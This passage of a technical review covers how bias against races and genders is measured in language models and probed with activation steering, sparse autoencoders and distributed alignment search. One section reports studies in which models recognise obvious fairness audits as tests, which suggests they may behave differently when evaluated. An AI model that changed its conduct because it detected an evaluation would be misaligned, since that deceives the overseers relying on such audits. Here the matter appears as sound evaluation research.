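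The prompt test and the edit are much more informative together than separately. Changing names shows that names affect decisions, but not whether the effect comes from race, class or how familiar a name is. An edit shows that decisions respond to an internal signal, but they may respond only at strengths that no real name produces, as with λ = 40 in the mortgage experiment. Here, ordinary names produced the gap, and giving every applicant the same value along the race and gender directions nearly eliminated it. That is good evidence that much of the names' effect passes through those directions.

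The college test strengthens the case because it used a different cue. The same edit reduced Mistral's gap from nearly 8 points to 1 and Gemma-3 12B's from nearly 8 to 2, and both gaps now favoured the White colleges. A college and a first name have little in common besides the race they suggest, so a direction that matters for both is more likely to represent race than some peculiarity of names.

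Karvonen and Marks edited the race and gender directions together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They report no comparison with edits along unrelated directions, and those edits might also have narrowed the gaps by disturbing the model. They could not edit the commercial models, so it is not known whether the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have the same internal cause.

### What a name carries and what it leaves out

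A name can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records and checked in a street survey that people associated them with the intended race. To test whether employers were reacting to class instead, they compared the callback rate for each name with the average education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

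Language models may interpret the same kinds of names differently. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what each name in its tests suggested. One model judged 93% of the Black names to be of lower social status, while a Qwen model gave none of them that rating, and no model gave it to any White name. For the first model, replacing a White name with a Black one almost always changes apparent class as well as apparent race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that names can carry cultural and institutional associations, such as a surname that a model links to an elite university. Swapping colleges causes similar problems because they differ in prestige and region. Karvonen and Marks chose pairs from the same cities to limit these differences.

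A direction computed from names also captures these associations. If a model associates Black names with lower status, the average difference between its Black-name and White-name activations will contain some information about status, and an edit along that direction will change the model's representation of both race and status. So even if the edit removes a gap in decisions between names, that doesn't prove the model was responding to race alone.

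The measured bias can change with the cue used to signal race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Explicit and implicit cues for race also gave different results in Cyberey and colleagues' steering audit. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that judgements of employability differed between tests with names and tests with dialect. The paper suggests that developers' training may have corrected, or overcorrected, the bias that is easiest to audit and left the rest. That would fit the recent preference for Black names, but it remains a conjecture.

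Matched pairs also hold fixed many details that vary with race in real life, including neighbourhood, schooling and gaps in employment. A model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes could reject far more Black applicants than White ones and still show no gap in a name test, because both applications in every pair have the same postcode. The test measures whether the name itself matters, but not how different groups would fare if real applicants used the system. Adjusting a race direction until the name gap closes may therefore leave the difference in rejection rates unchanged.

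### How much the wording matters

The fairness games have a similar problem, because there are many equally neutral ways to ask someone to divide money. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten versions of the dictator game's instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's request.

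Most models tended to split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28% on average. DeepSeek's V3 model and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split in nearly every version. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the prompt gave the unit as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. Short system prompts, such as one that describes the model as a helpful assistant, usually made little difference, but DeepSeek's longer system prompt made several models more generous. Each model extracted the final split from its own free-form answer, so some of the variation may come from errors at that step.

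In a steering experiment, the spread across neutral wordings sets a minimum for what counts as an effect. If a model's average gift varies by 15 units between equivalent prompts, a change of 10 units at λ = 1 in one prompt could easily disappear or reverse in another. The remedy is to run every wording at every value of λ and compare each wording's results across those values, as with the names.

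Results for commercial models also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. A year after the first test, only one of the original four models was still available under the same name, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Downloading an open-weight model avoids this problem and ensures that the prompt test and the internal edit apply to the same model.

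### Whether models recognise the test

A model might also behave more fairly because the prompt looks like a test of fairness. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled different races, the typical model split the money evenly every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, it did so in 2% of cases. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the obvious version as an audit, but points out that an even split is the right answer when the requests are the same.

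Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five newer models what they thought counterfactual prompts were for. When four applications appeared side by side and differed only in the race that the name suggested, the models described 89% of the prompts as tests of fairness or bias. They described 2% of prompts this way when the applications also differed in quality, and none when the prompt contained a single application.

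This is good evidence that models can identify an obvious audit when asked about it afterwards, but weaker evidence that recognising it changes their decisions. When the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models still described 89% of prompts as fairness tests, and again ranked the applicants equally in all of those cases. The equal rankings may therefore be a response to nearly identical applications and have nothing to do with race. Disguising the test did not uncover a bias either, as none of the study's 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction for multiple testing.

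Submitting one application per prompt, as Karvonen and Marks did, is safer for a steering experiment. It makes the comparison less obvious and avoids another artefact that Vohra and Ravikiran measured, a small advantage for the applicant listed first. It may not completely hide the experiment's purpose, though. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fairness test for 96% of single applications and Claude Sonnet 5 for 10%. But the models together also chose it for 74% of the disguised prompts that contained no demographic contrast, so the list of purposes probably suggested the answer.

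## Finding the direction that stands for race, gender or fairness

To edit a model's representation of race or gender, a researcher first needs to find a direction in the model's activations that stands for it. Different methods can give different directions for the same concept in the same model. Most methods start from contrast data, two sets of texts that should differ only in the concept. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and computes a vector from them.

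### Subtracting one group's average from the other's

The most common method is the difference of means. If A is a set of applications with Black names and B the same applications with White names, the direction is

d = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B)

Tripathy and Buckmann found their race direction this way.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 3) for group A and (−0.2, 1.4) for group B. The difference is d = (1.2, 1.6), and its length is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation onto u is their dot product, which measures how far along the direction the activation lies:

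- Group A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3
- Group B: 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1

Adding d to group B's average gives group A's average. An applicant whose activation is (2, 1) has a projection of 2, halfway between the groups.

This method needs few examples and no training, but d includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose the first number tracks race, the second tracks formality, and group B's texts are less formal. Steering along (0.6, 0.8) would then change formality more than race. If the researcher balanced formality across the two sets, the average difference in the second number would be zero and the direction would be (1, 0).

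### When the contrast captures dialect or stereotypes

In their 2026 audit, Cyberey and colleagues built a race vector from sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English. One of their two datasets pairs tweets in African American Language with human translations into White Mainstream English. The two versions of each tweet share a topic but differ in dialect and probably in tone. If the vector changes a decision, the model may therefore be responding to how a person writes, regardless of their race.

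As a check, they computed another vector from texts that people had written both as themselves and as a member of another race. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 0 meaning perpendicular and 1 meaning the same direction. For the race vectors it was 0.58 to 0.84, though the 0.58 means little because it compares vectors from different layers. For two gender vectors, one from these same texts and one from sentences written by ChatGPT, it was 0.86 to 0.97. Random vectors in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so the race vectors have something in common, but they aren't interchangeable. In a college admissions task, the race vectors gave Llama-3.1-8B sensitivity scores with opposite signs, although both scores were close to zero. The texts used for the check also have a weakness, since people writing as a member of another race may fall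 back on stereotypes.

The main gender vector comes from the ChatGPT sentences, which describe people with stereotypically male or female traits. Cyberey and colleagues include such associations deliberately, because a model can discriminate on them too. But a hiring model that responds to this vector may be responding to a trait such as assertiveness rather than gender. There is good evidence that the vector also tracks gender itself. In four models, the projections of first names onto it correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among US babies given those names.

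### Weighting texts by the model's own guesses

The difference of means counts every text equally, even one whose gender barely registers in the model's output. In their 2025 paper, Cyberey and colleagues proposed a weighted mean difference instead. They asked the model which gender a sentence suggests and computed a disparity score from its answer:

s(x) = P(female) − P(male)

Sentences with s between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral, and their average activation, h₀, serves as the starting point. For the set F of sentences that the model associates with women,

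v_F = Σ s(x) · (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

where h(x) is the activation for sentence x. A sentence with s = 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. They computed v_M for men in the same way, scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted v_M from v_F.

On sentences not used for extraction, projections onto the weighted direction correlated more strongly with disparity scores than projections onto the difference-of-means direction in six of eight models. The two methods tied in the other two. The weighted method raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.88 in Qwen-7B and from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 in Granite-3.1-8B. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the typical size of Llama's disparity scores from 0.65 to 0.60, and removing the weighted direction lowered it from 0.65 to 0.32. In Ministral-8B, removing the difference-of-means direction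 worked slightly better, leaving a typical size of 0.05 compared with 0.07 for the weighted direction.

The correlation test favours the weighted method because the disparity score that sets the weights is also the score the methods are tested against. The test also uses a direct question about gender, and the direction that best predicts the model's answers may not be the one that affects a loan decision. Relying on the model's guesses can also change which concept the vector represents. In the dialect data, the model often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label, so the "race" vector reflects the model's associations more than the labels.

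### Using the weights of a probe

A probe's weights also form a direction. The probe estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to group A as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights w then point from group B towards group A.

However, training chooses w to separate the groups, and that direction can differ from the one between their averages. In the two-number example, the first number might have a variance of 1 within each group and the second a variance of 4. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier weights each number by the difference between the group averages divided by that number's variance. The weights are (1.2/1, 1.6/4) = (1.2, 0.4), or (0.95, 0.32) at unit length. The probe gives little weight to the second number because it is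 noisy, even though the groups differ more on it. Moving group B's average two units along the probe's direction takes it to about (1.7, 2.0), whereas group A's average is (1, 3). A direction that detects race well can therefore be a poor one for steering.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero:

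- z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)
- ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc, b_enc) turns the activation h into the list z, and σ sets small values to zero. The decoder (W_dec, b_dec) turns z back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training penalises both the error in ĥ and the number of non-zero entries in z. Each entry in z is a feature, and its column in W_dec is the direction to use for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explains that the encoder's weights are less suitable because, like a probe's, they are detectors and may reflect more than the signal of interest.

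The researcher still has to find the right feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. That feature may not exist, and Tripathy and Buckmann's search for race features in the mortgage model failed.

A feature that responds to a concept in the prompt may have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features on how well they detect a concept in the prompt and how well they steer the output, and found that few did well on both. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately didn't bring the concept into the text, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 scored zero on detection, but amplifying it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

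### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The detection score is how often a method scores a text containing the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score is their harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

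| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Using labelled texts to choose a sparse autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. High detection accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a race direction will work for an intervention.

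Later work has improved the results for sparse autoencoders. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the steering score in layer 20 of the larger model reached 0.546, compared with 0.191 in AxBench. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because their score without it was 0.293. It also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, which leaves an easier set. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for the number of concepts kept. Compared with no filter, the same filter did about 6% worse on this measure in the smaller model, while selecting features on evidence about both inputs and outputs did 23% better.

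Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with many of these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than a prompt. Removing the filter that selected features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference, which suggests that poor labels explain much of the weak result in AxBench.

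Choosing features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour remains risky. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest correlations are often not the best for steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a coefficient used to select features was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

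AxBench tests whether a model writes about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so its ranking of methods may differ for decisions such as loan approvals. The difference of means is still a sensible starting point for race and gender, where contrast data are easy to make. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which concepts matter.

### Choosing the layer and the token

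Arad and colleagues found that in the Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly respond to words in the prompt, while those in the last third mostly promote words in the output. A direction from a very late layer may therefore represent the word "she" or "deny" rather than the concept behind it. In their 2025 paper, Cyberey and colleagues excluded the 5% of layers closest to the output. From the rest, they chose the layer where projections least often fell on the wrong side for the sentence's gender, giving more weight to clear cases.

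In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) also began with detection. They trained a classifier on each layer of Mistral 7B, and biased and unbiased answers became easy to separate at layers 13 and 14. They then steered each layer in turn on validation questions, and accuracy rose around the same layers. The AxBench results make this second check worth the effort.

The token position matters because a token's activation can only include information from the text up to that point. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, the activation at "bar" is the same in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", since the words that settle its meaning come later. Most studies therefore use the last token. But the last token's activation also reflects the answer the model is about to give. If the two sets of contrast prompts tend to lead to different answers, the direction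 will partly stand for the difference between "approve" and "deny".

### Keeping the test data separate

A direction can fit quirks of the texts that produced it, and trying many layers and values of λ gives the researcher more chances to find an effect by luck. If steering had no real effect in any of a model's 48 layers, and each layer's test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one layer would appear to work would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Siddique and colleagues avoided these problems by using 300 pairs of prompts to find each direction, 300 other questions to choose the layer and strength, and 600 more for the final test.

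New examples from the same source would still share its confounds, so the test should preferably use another task as well. Another task can also reveal a shift in all the projections. When Cyberey and colleagues applied their gender vector for Qwen-1.8B to a pronoun task, the projections had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's bias, but most were on the female side, even for sentences where the model favoured "he". In the two-number example, adding (1, 1) to every activation would raise the two groups' projections from 3 and 1 to 4.4 and 2.4. Both would be above the old midpoint of 2, so an edit based on it would treat everyone as group A. Cyberey and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting the average activation of a third of the new task's examples.

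### FairSteer and the option of not answering

Contrast data for fairness as a norm are harder to design because someone must decide what counts as a fair answer. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses 110 pairs of prompts from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one pair, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have arranged a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. The "unbiased" prompt ends with the letter for "Not enough information" and the "biased" one with the letter for the older person. The steering vector, d, is the average difference between the activations at these last tokens.

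FairSteer adds the vector only when a classifier detects bias in the activation at the last token:

- h′ = h + d, if the classifier's probability of "unbiased" is below 0.5
- h′ = h otherwise

Applying the vector only when a classifier triggers it leaves most other answers unchanged, which is useful in a product. In a causal test, it makes a null result harder to interpret, because the vector may have had no effect or the classifier may not have triggered it. A researcher testing the vector should therefore apply it to every prompt.

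FairSteer raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on BBQ from 71.0% to 90.2%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the classifier's data included all 58,492 BBQ questions and the test also used BBQ. The vector also may not represent fairness, because averaging over many pairs cancels out differences in the answer letters but not the difference between declining to answer and naming a person.

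The other results partly fit this explanation. The same model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0% on UnQover, a set of questions that deliberately lack the information needed to answer them. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of a more and a less stereotyped sentence, so the model has no way to decline. Its preference for the stereotyped sentence fell only from 67.8% to 66.8%, where 50% would be neutral. Siddique and colleagues, whose pairs also differ in the answer letter, report average gains of 12.8% on BBQ but only 1% on StereoSet, which also uses sentence probabilities.

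Declining to answer can't fully explain the BBQ results, because half of the benchmark's questions do contain the answer and a model that always declined would score only about 50%. FairSteer also lowered GPT-4's ratings of stereotyping in text written by Vicuna-13B from 20.3 to 14.2 out of 100.

### Training the edit on the outcomes

Direct Steering Optimization needs no contrast data. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, change activations with the formula

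h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, finds the vectors a and b. In the text version, the model has to say which of two people, each described by occupation, a pronoun refers to. If its answers for an occupation are mostly stereotypical, a stereotypical answer earns −1 and an anti-stereotypical one +1. If they are mostly anti-stereotypical, the rewards are reversed. The model therefore earns most by balancing the two. Further terms keep the edit sparse and the model's behaviour close to the original.

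With 600 training examples, this reduced the average gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers in Qwen2.5-3B from 60.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of questions that had a clear answer, up from 13.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell from 58.5 to 26.9 points while the rate of "don't know" hardly changed, so the method doesn't work only by making models decline to answer.

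These results show that an edit can move the model's policy towards balanced outcomes, but not that the model already had a representation of fairness or used one. The reward depends only on the answers, so training can use anything that balances them. For an ambiguous sentence, an edit that made the model choose whichever person comes first would be enough if the order of the occupations was balanced, even though it would involve neither gender nor fairness.

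A difference of means is better evidence because the researcher computes it without using the decisions it will later be tested on, so adding it might not change them as predicted. An edit trained to change the decisions is expected to work on similar ones. The same concern applies to ReFT-r1, the best of the internal methods in the AxBench table, which is partly trained on the desired outputs, and to the subspaces that distributed alignment search learns, which the next section covers. A trained edit would be better evidence about the model's existing representations if it closely matched a gender direction found from separate contrast data, or if it also worked on decisions very different from those in its training.

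## Changing the representation: adding, removing, clamping and swapping

Once a researcher has a direction, they can edit an activation along it in several ways, which can produce opposite answers about the same applicant. Every edit in this section changes the activation's projection onto the direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The edits differ in the projection's final value.

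### Five edits and the question behind each

Let h be the activation, u the direction scaled to length 1, and h · u the projection.

- Adding: h′ = h + λu. Would the decision change if the signal were stronger or, for negative λ, weaker?
- Removing: h′ = h − (h · u)u. Does the decision depend on this part of the activation?
- Clamping: h′ = h − (h · u − m)u, where m is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Would the decision change if the signal no longer distinguished the groups?
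- Resetting and then adding: h′ = h − (h · u)u + λu. What would the decision be if the signal had exactly the value λ?
- Swapping: h′ = h − (h · u)u + (h_s · u)u, where h_s is the activation from another input, called the source. What would the decision be if this applicant had the source's signal?

In the two-number example from the previous section, u is (0.6, 0.8) and the average projection is 3 for group A and 1 for group B, so m is 2. Take an applicant whose activation is (3, 1). Its projection onto u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Suppose the model computes a score with the weights (1, −0.5) and approves anyone who scores above 2.2. This applicant scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the model approves them.

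| Edit | New projection | New activation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | Approve |
| Adding 2 | 4.6 | (4.2, 2.6) | 2.9 | Approve |
| Removing | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.98 | Deny |
| Clamping to 2 | 2 | (2.64, 0.52) | 2.38 | Approve |
| Resetting, then adding 2 | 2 | (2.64, 0.52) | 2.38 | Approve |
| Swapping in a projection of 1 | 1 | (2.04, −0.28) | 2.18 | Deny |

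Moving one unit along u changes the score by 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The score must fall by 0.3 to reach the threshold, which takes 1.5 units, so the model denies the application once the projection drops below 1.1. Removal sets the projection to 0 and the swap sets it to 1, so both flip the decision. Clamping sets it to 2 and adding increases it, so neither does. Adding −2 would also have flipped the decision, by lowering the score to 2.1.

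Removal sets this applicant's value to zero, which is not neutral because the averages are 3 for group A and 1 for group B. It pushes the applicant beyond the average member of group B, and it would lower that average member's own score by 0.2. If removal reduces approvals in both groups, the cause may be an unusual activation and have little to do with the difference between the groups. Clamping to the midpoint instead lowers the average score in group A by 0.2 and raises it in group B by the same amount. Karvonen and Marks chose clamping for a similar reason, after plain removal left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers in early trials.

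The swap gives the applicant a value that real members of group B have, so a flip after a swap is better evidence about how the model treats the two groups. In this example, the applicant would lose the approval with group B's average signal but keep it with a neutral one.

Adding λ = 2 shifts every applicant by 2 along the direction, so the differences between them remain. Resetting first puts every applicant at exactly 2, which makes results at a given λ easier to compare across applicants but also deletes anything else the direction encodes. Clamping to the midpoint m is the same as resetting with λ = m.

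Karvonen and Marks clamped race and gender at once:

h′ = h − (h · u_race − m_race)u_race − (h · u_gender − m_gender)u_gender

If the two directions overlap, correcting the projection onto one also shifts the projection onto the other a little, so neither lands exactly on its midpoint. The method also divided each entry of the difference between group averages by that entry's standard deviation before scaling the direction to length 1. This gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons, and it reduced the loss of general knowledge in the Gemma-3 models.

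### Distributed alignment search

A concept with more than two groups may need several directions, which span a subspace. The same edits work with a matrix P in place of the projection onto u, where P keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace. Swapping then becomes h′ = h − Ph + Ph_s.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a subspace by training. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with an intermediate variable such as the applicant's race. The test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs a base input and a source input, copies the variable's value from source to base in the algorithm, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the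 two give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches:

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps)

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a perfect score for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

A small network in Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why the choice of directions matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each input has its own direction, but each unit contains a mixture of both inputs. The network adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first input from the source should give (1, 1), and so "true". But copying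 the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If the researcher rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is the first input and the answer is right.

DAS searches for the rotation automatically. It starts from an arbitrary rotation, makes many swaps, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation in small steps so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's more often. In the original method, the researcher has to choose the number of dimensions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number too.

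### Nguyen and Tan's race subspace

In April 2025, Nguyen and Tan used DAS to look for representations of race in two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They invented two families of tasks, one about university admissions and one about hiring. In the admissions tasks, an applicant to one of 20 universities has a grade average between 1.0 and 4.0, up to eight club memberships and up to three strong recommendation letters. In the hiring tasks, an applicant for one of 40 jobs has up to 20 years of experience, a degree and up to three referrals. Only the applicant's first name indicates race, and each of the four racial groups has 100 names. The model answers "Yes" or "No".

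Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts on which the decisions differed by race, so these tasks don't measure how biased the models usually are. Telling Gemma not to discriminate increased its bias in admissions, from a BiasScore of 13.54 to 19.60, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.07. Stronger wording made the model reject almost everyone.

For DAS, they used the model's answers instead of writing an algorithm for admissions decisions. In one pair, the base is Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters. Gemma's answer for him is "Yes". The source is Deandre, who has an average of 1.61, no clubs and one letter. When the prompt gives Scott's qualifications with Deandre's name, Gemma's answer is "No". The swap should therefore change Scott's "Yes" to "No" without carrying over Deandre's grades.

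Nguyen and Tan trained on 2,000 such pairs for Gemma's admissions tasks and tested on 4,860 others. They balanced the pairs by how the answer should change. If the four possible combinations were equally common, an edit that did nothing would score 50%. Gemma's best accuracy was 85% for admissions, at layer 10 of 18, and 84% for hiring, at layer 12, both at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy reached only 66% at the last token of the name, which may be partly because names of different lengths misalign the tokens. LLaMA's best accuracy was a little over 70%.

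Deandre's application is weak, so a swap that copied his rejection would also turn Scott's "Yes" into a "No". Comparing the subspace swap with a swap of the whole activation helps to rule this out. If the subspace held only the source's answer, swapping it should do no better than swapping everything. In Gemma's admissions tasks, the subspace swap did better for all 20 universities. In hiring, a whole-activation swap or a random swap was sometimes the best. Nguyen and Tan point out that an edit that changes nothing is usually right for jobs where names rarely affect the answer.

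They then tried to remove the bias in two ways. Averaging takes the part of each applicant's activation that lies in the race subspace and replaces it with the average over many applicants, much as clamping does for a single direction. Removal deletes that part. For comparison, they also averaged the whole activation and removed a random subspace of the same size. The table shows Gemma's BiasScore, followed in brackets by the percentage-point change in the acceptance rate.

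| Edit | Admissions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 |
| Averaging the race subspace | 5.75 (+5.0) | 5.31 (+2.3) |
| Removing the race subspace | 2.60 (+7.6) | 0 (−64.4) |
| Averaging the whole activation | 11.94 (−0.8) | 29.30 (−23.8) |
| Removing a random subspace | 0 (−55.4) | 0 (−64.4) |

The zeros are failures, because the model rejected everyone in those cases. Averaging the race subspace was the only edit that reduced bias in both tasks and kept the acceptance rate about the same. In admissions, it cut the share of profiles on which the name mattered by more than half, to between 11% and 13%. It also reversed the gap of about 12 points in favour of White applicants. After the edit, Gemma admitted 57.5% of White applicants and 62.75% of Black applicants.

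The random control provides limited evidence because removing 500 random dimensions sets a quarter of the activation's dimensions to zero, which can be disruptive, as the worked example shows. The proper comparison for averaging the race subspace would be averaging a random subspace, which Nguyen and Tan do not report.

Averaging the whole activation at the last token also averages the race subspace, yet in admissions it left the bias almost as large as before. The most likely explanation is that later layers can still get information about the name from earlier tokens, which would give the name more than one way to affect the decision. But it is unclear why averaging only the race subspace would then reduce the bias when averaging the whole activation barely reduces it.

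LLaMA's results were worse. Averaging lowered its BiasScore in admissions from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised it in hiring from 26.79 to 37.84. After the edit, LLaMA's hiring rate fell from 83% to 19.75% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 84.5% for White applicants.

### Transfer to other tasks and prompts

If the subspace represents race in general, it should work outside the prompts that produced it. Nguyen and Tan took Gemma's subspace from the admissions tasks and applied it at layer 11 in three new settings: hiring, admissions with the profile written as a bulleted list, and admissions with the applicant's race stated outright.

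| New setting | No edit | Averaging the race subspace | Removing a random subspace | Averaging the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

In hiring, which Nguyen and Tan count as a success, removing a random subspace worked nearly as well as removing the race subspace, so the result is weak evidence that the race subspace transferred. At layer 12, removing a random subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant. Results vary so much between layers or random draws that a single random subspace is a poor baseline.

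In the list format, averaging cut acceptance to between 1% and 5% for every group, which explains the low BiasScore. Nguyen and Tan treat the change of format as minor, but the prompts also differ in their instructions and stated acceptance rates. The free-text prompt tells the model to be very selective and gives a rate of 1%, while the list prompt tells it to consider carefully and gives a rate of 20%. The failure may therefore have little to do with the format. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace.

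Transfer in the opposite direction worked somewhat better. A subspace from the list format reduced bias in free-text admissions from 10.94 to 6.44 and changed acceptance by only 2 points. A subspace from hiring reduced bias in admissions from 11.91 to 8.32, even though swaps with it were close to chance there. Nguyen and Tan suggest that debiasing is the easier test because it only has to disturb part of the race signal, while a swap has to insert the right value. For the same reason, successful debiasing is weaker evidence of what a subspace represents. In LLaMA, averaging the admissions subspace made the model hire every applicant.

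### What 500 dimensions out of 2,048 can prove

The race subspace has 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations, far more than should be needed to represent race. The differences between the average activations of four groups span at most three dimensions, so at least 497 of the 500 hold something else, such as differences between names within a group. LLaMA's race subspace is even larger, with 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions.

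A subspace this large overlaps with almost every direction. A random 500-dimensional subspace contains on average 500/2,048, or 24%, of the squared length of any given direction, or about half its length. Unless training avoided the direction for grades, for example, averaging the subspace would also remove some of the information about grades. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces debiased better because they interfered less with the rest of the activation, but training them required more examples.

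The subspace's size also makes it flexible. Choosing 500 dimensions out of 2,048 means setting 500 × 1,548 = 774,000 independent numbers, while the training data contained 2,000 yes-or-no answers. The 85% accuracy on new pairs shows that the subspace did not just fit the training pairs, but it could still encode facts about particular names. With 400 names and two in each pair, an average name would appear ten times in training, and the paper doesn't describe a test on names left out of training.

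The training target was the effect of replacing the name, and names convey more than race. The lists include men's and women's names, so if gender affects the decision, a subspace that reproduces the effect of the name must also encode gender. Geiger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity even at 100% accuracy. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but it held separate representations of the two words and none of the relation between them. Nguyen and Tan's subspace might likewise encode the identities of names, with later layers determining how each name affects the decision.

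A high IIA also doesn't show which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point more generally, about agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions.

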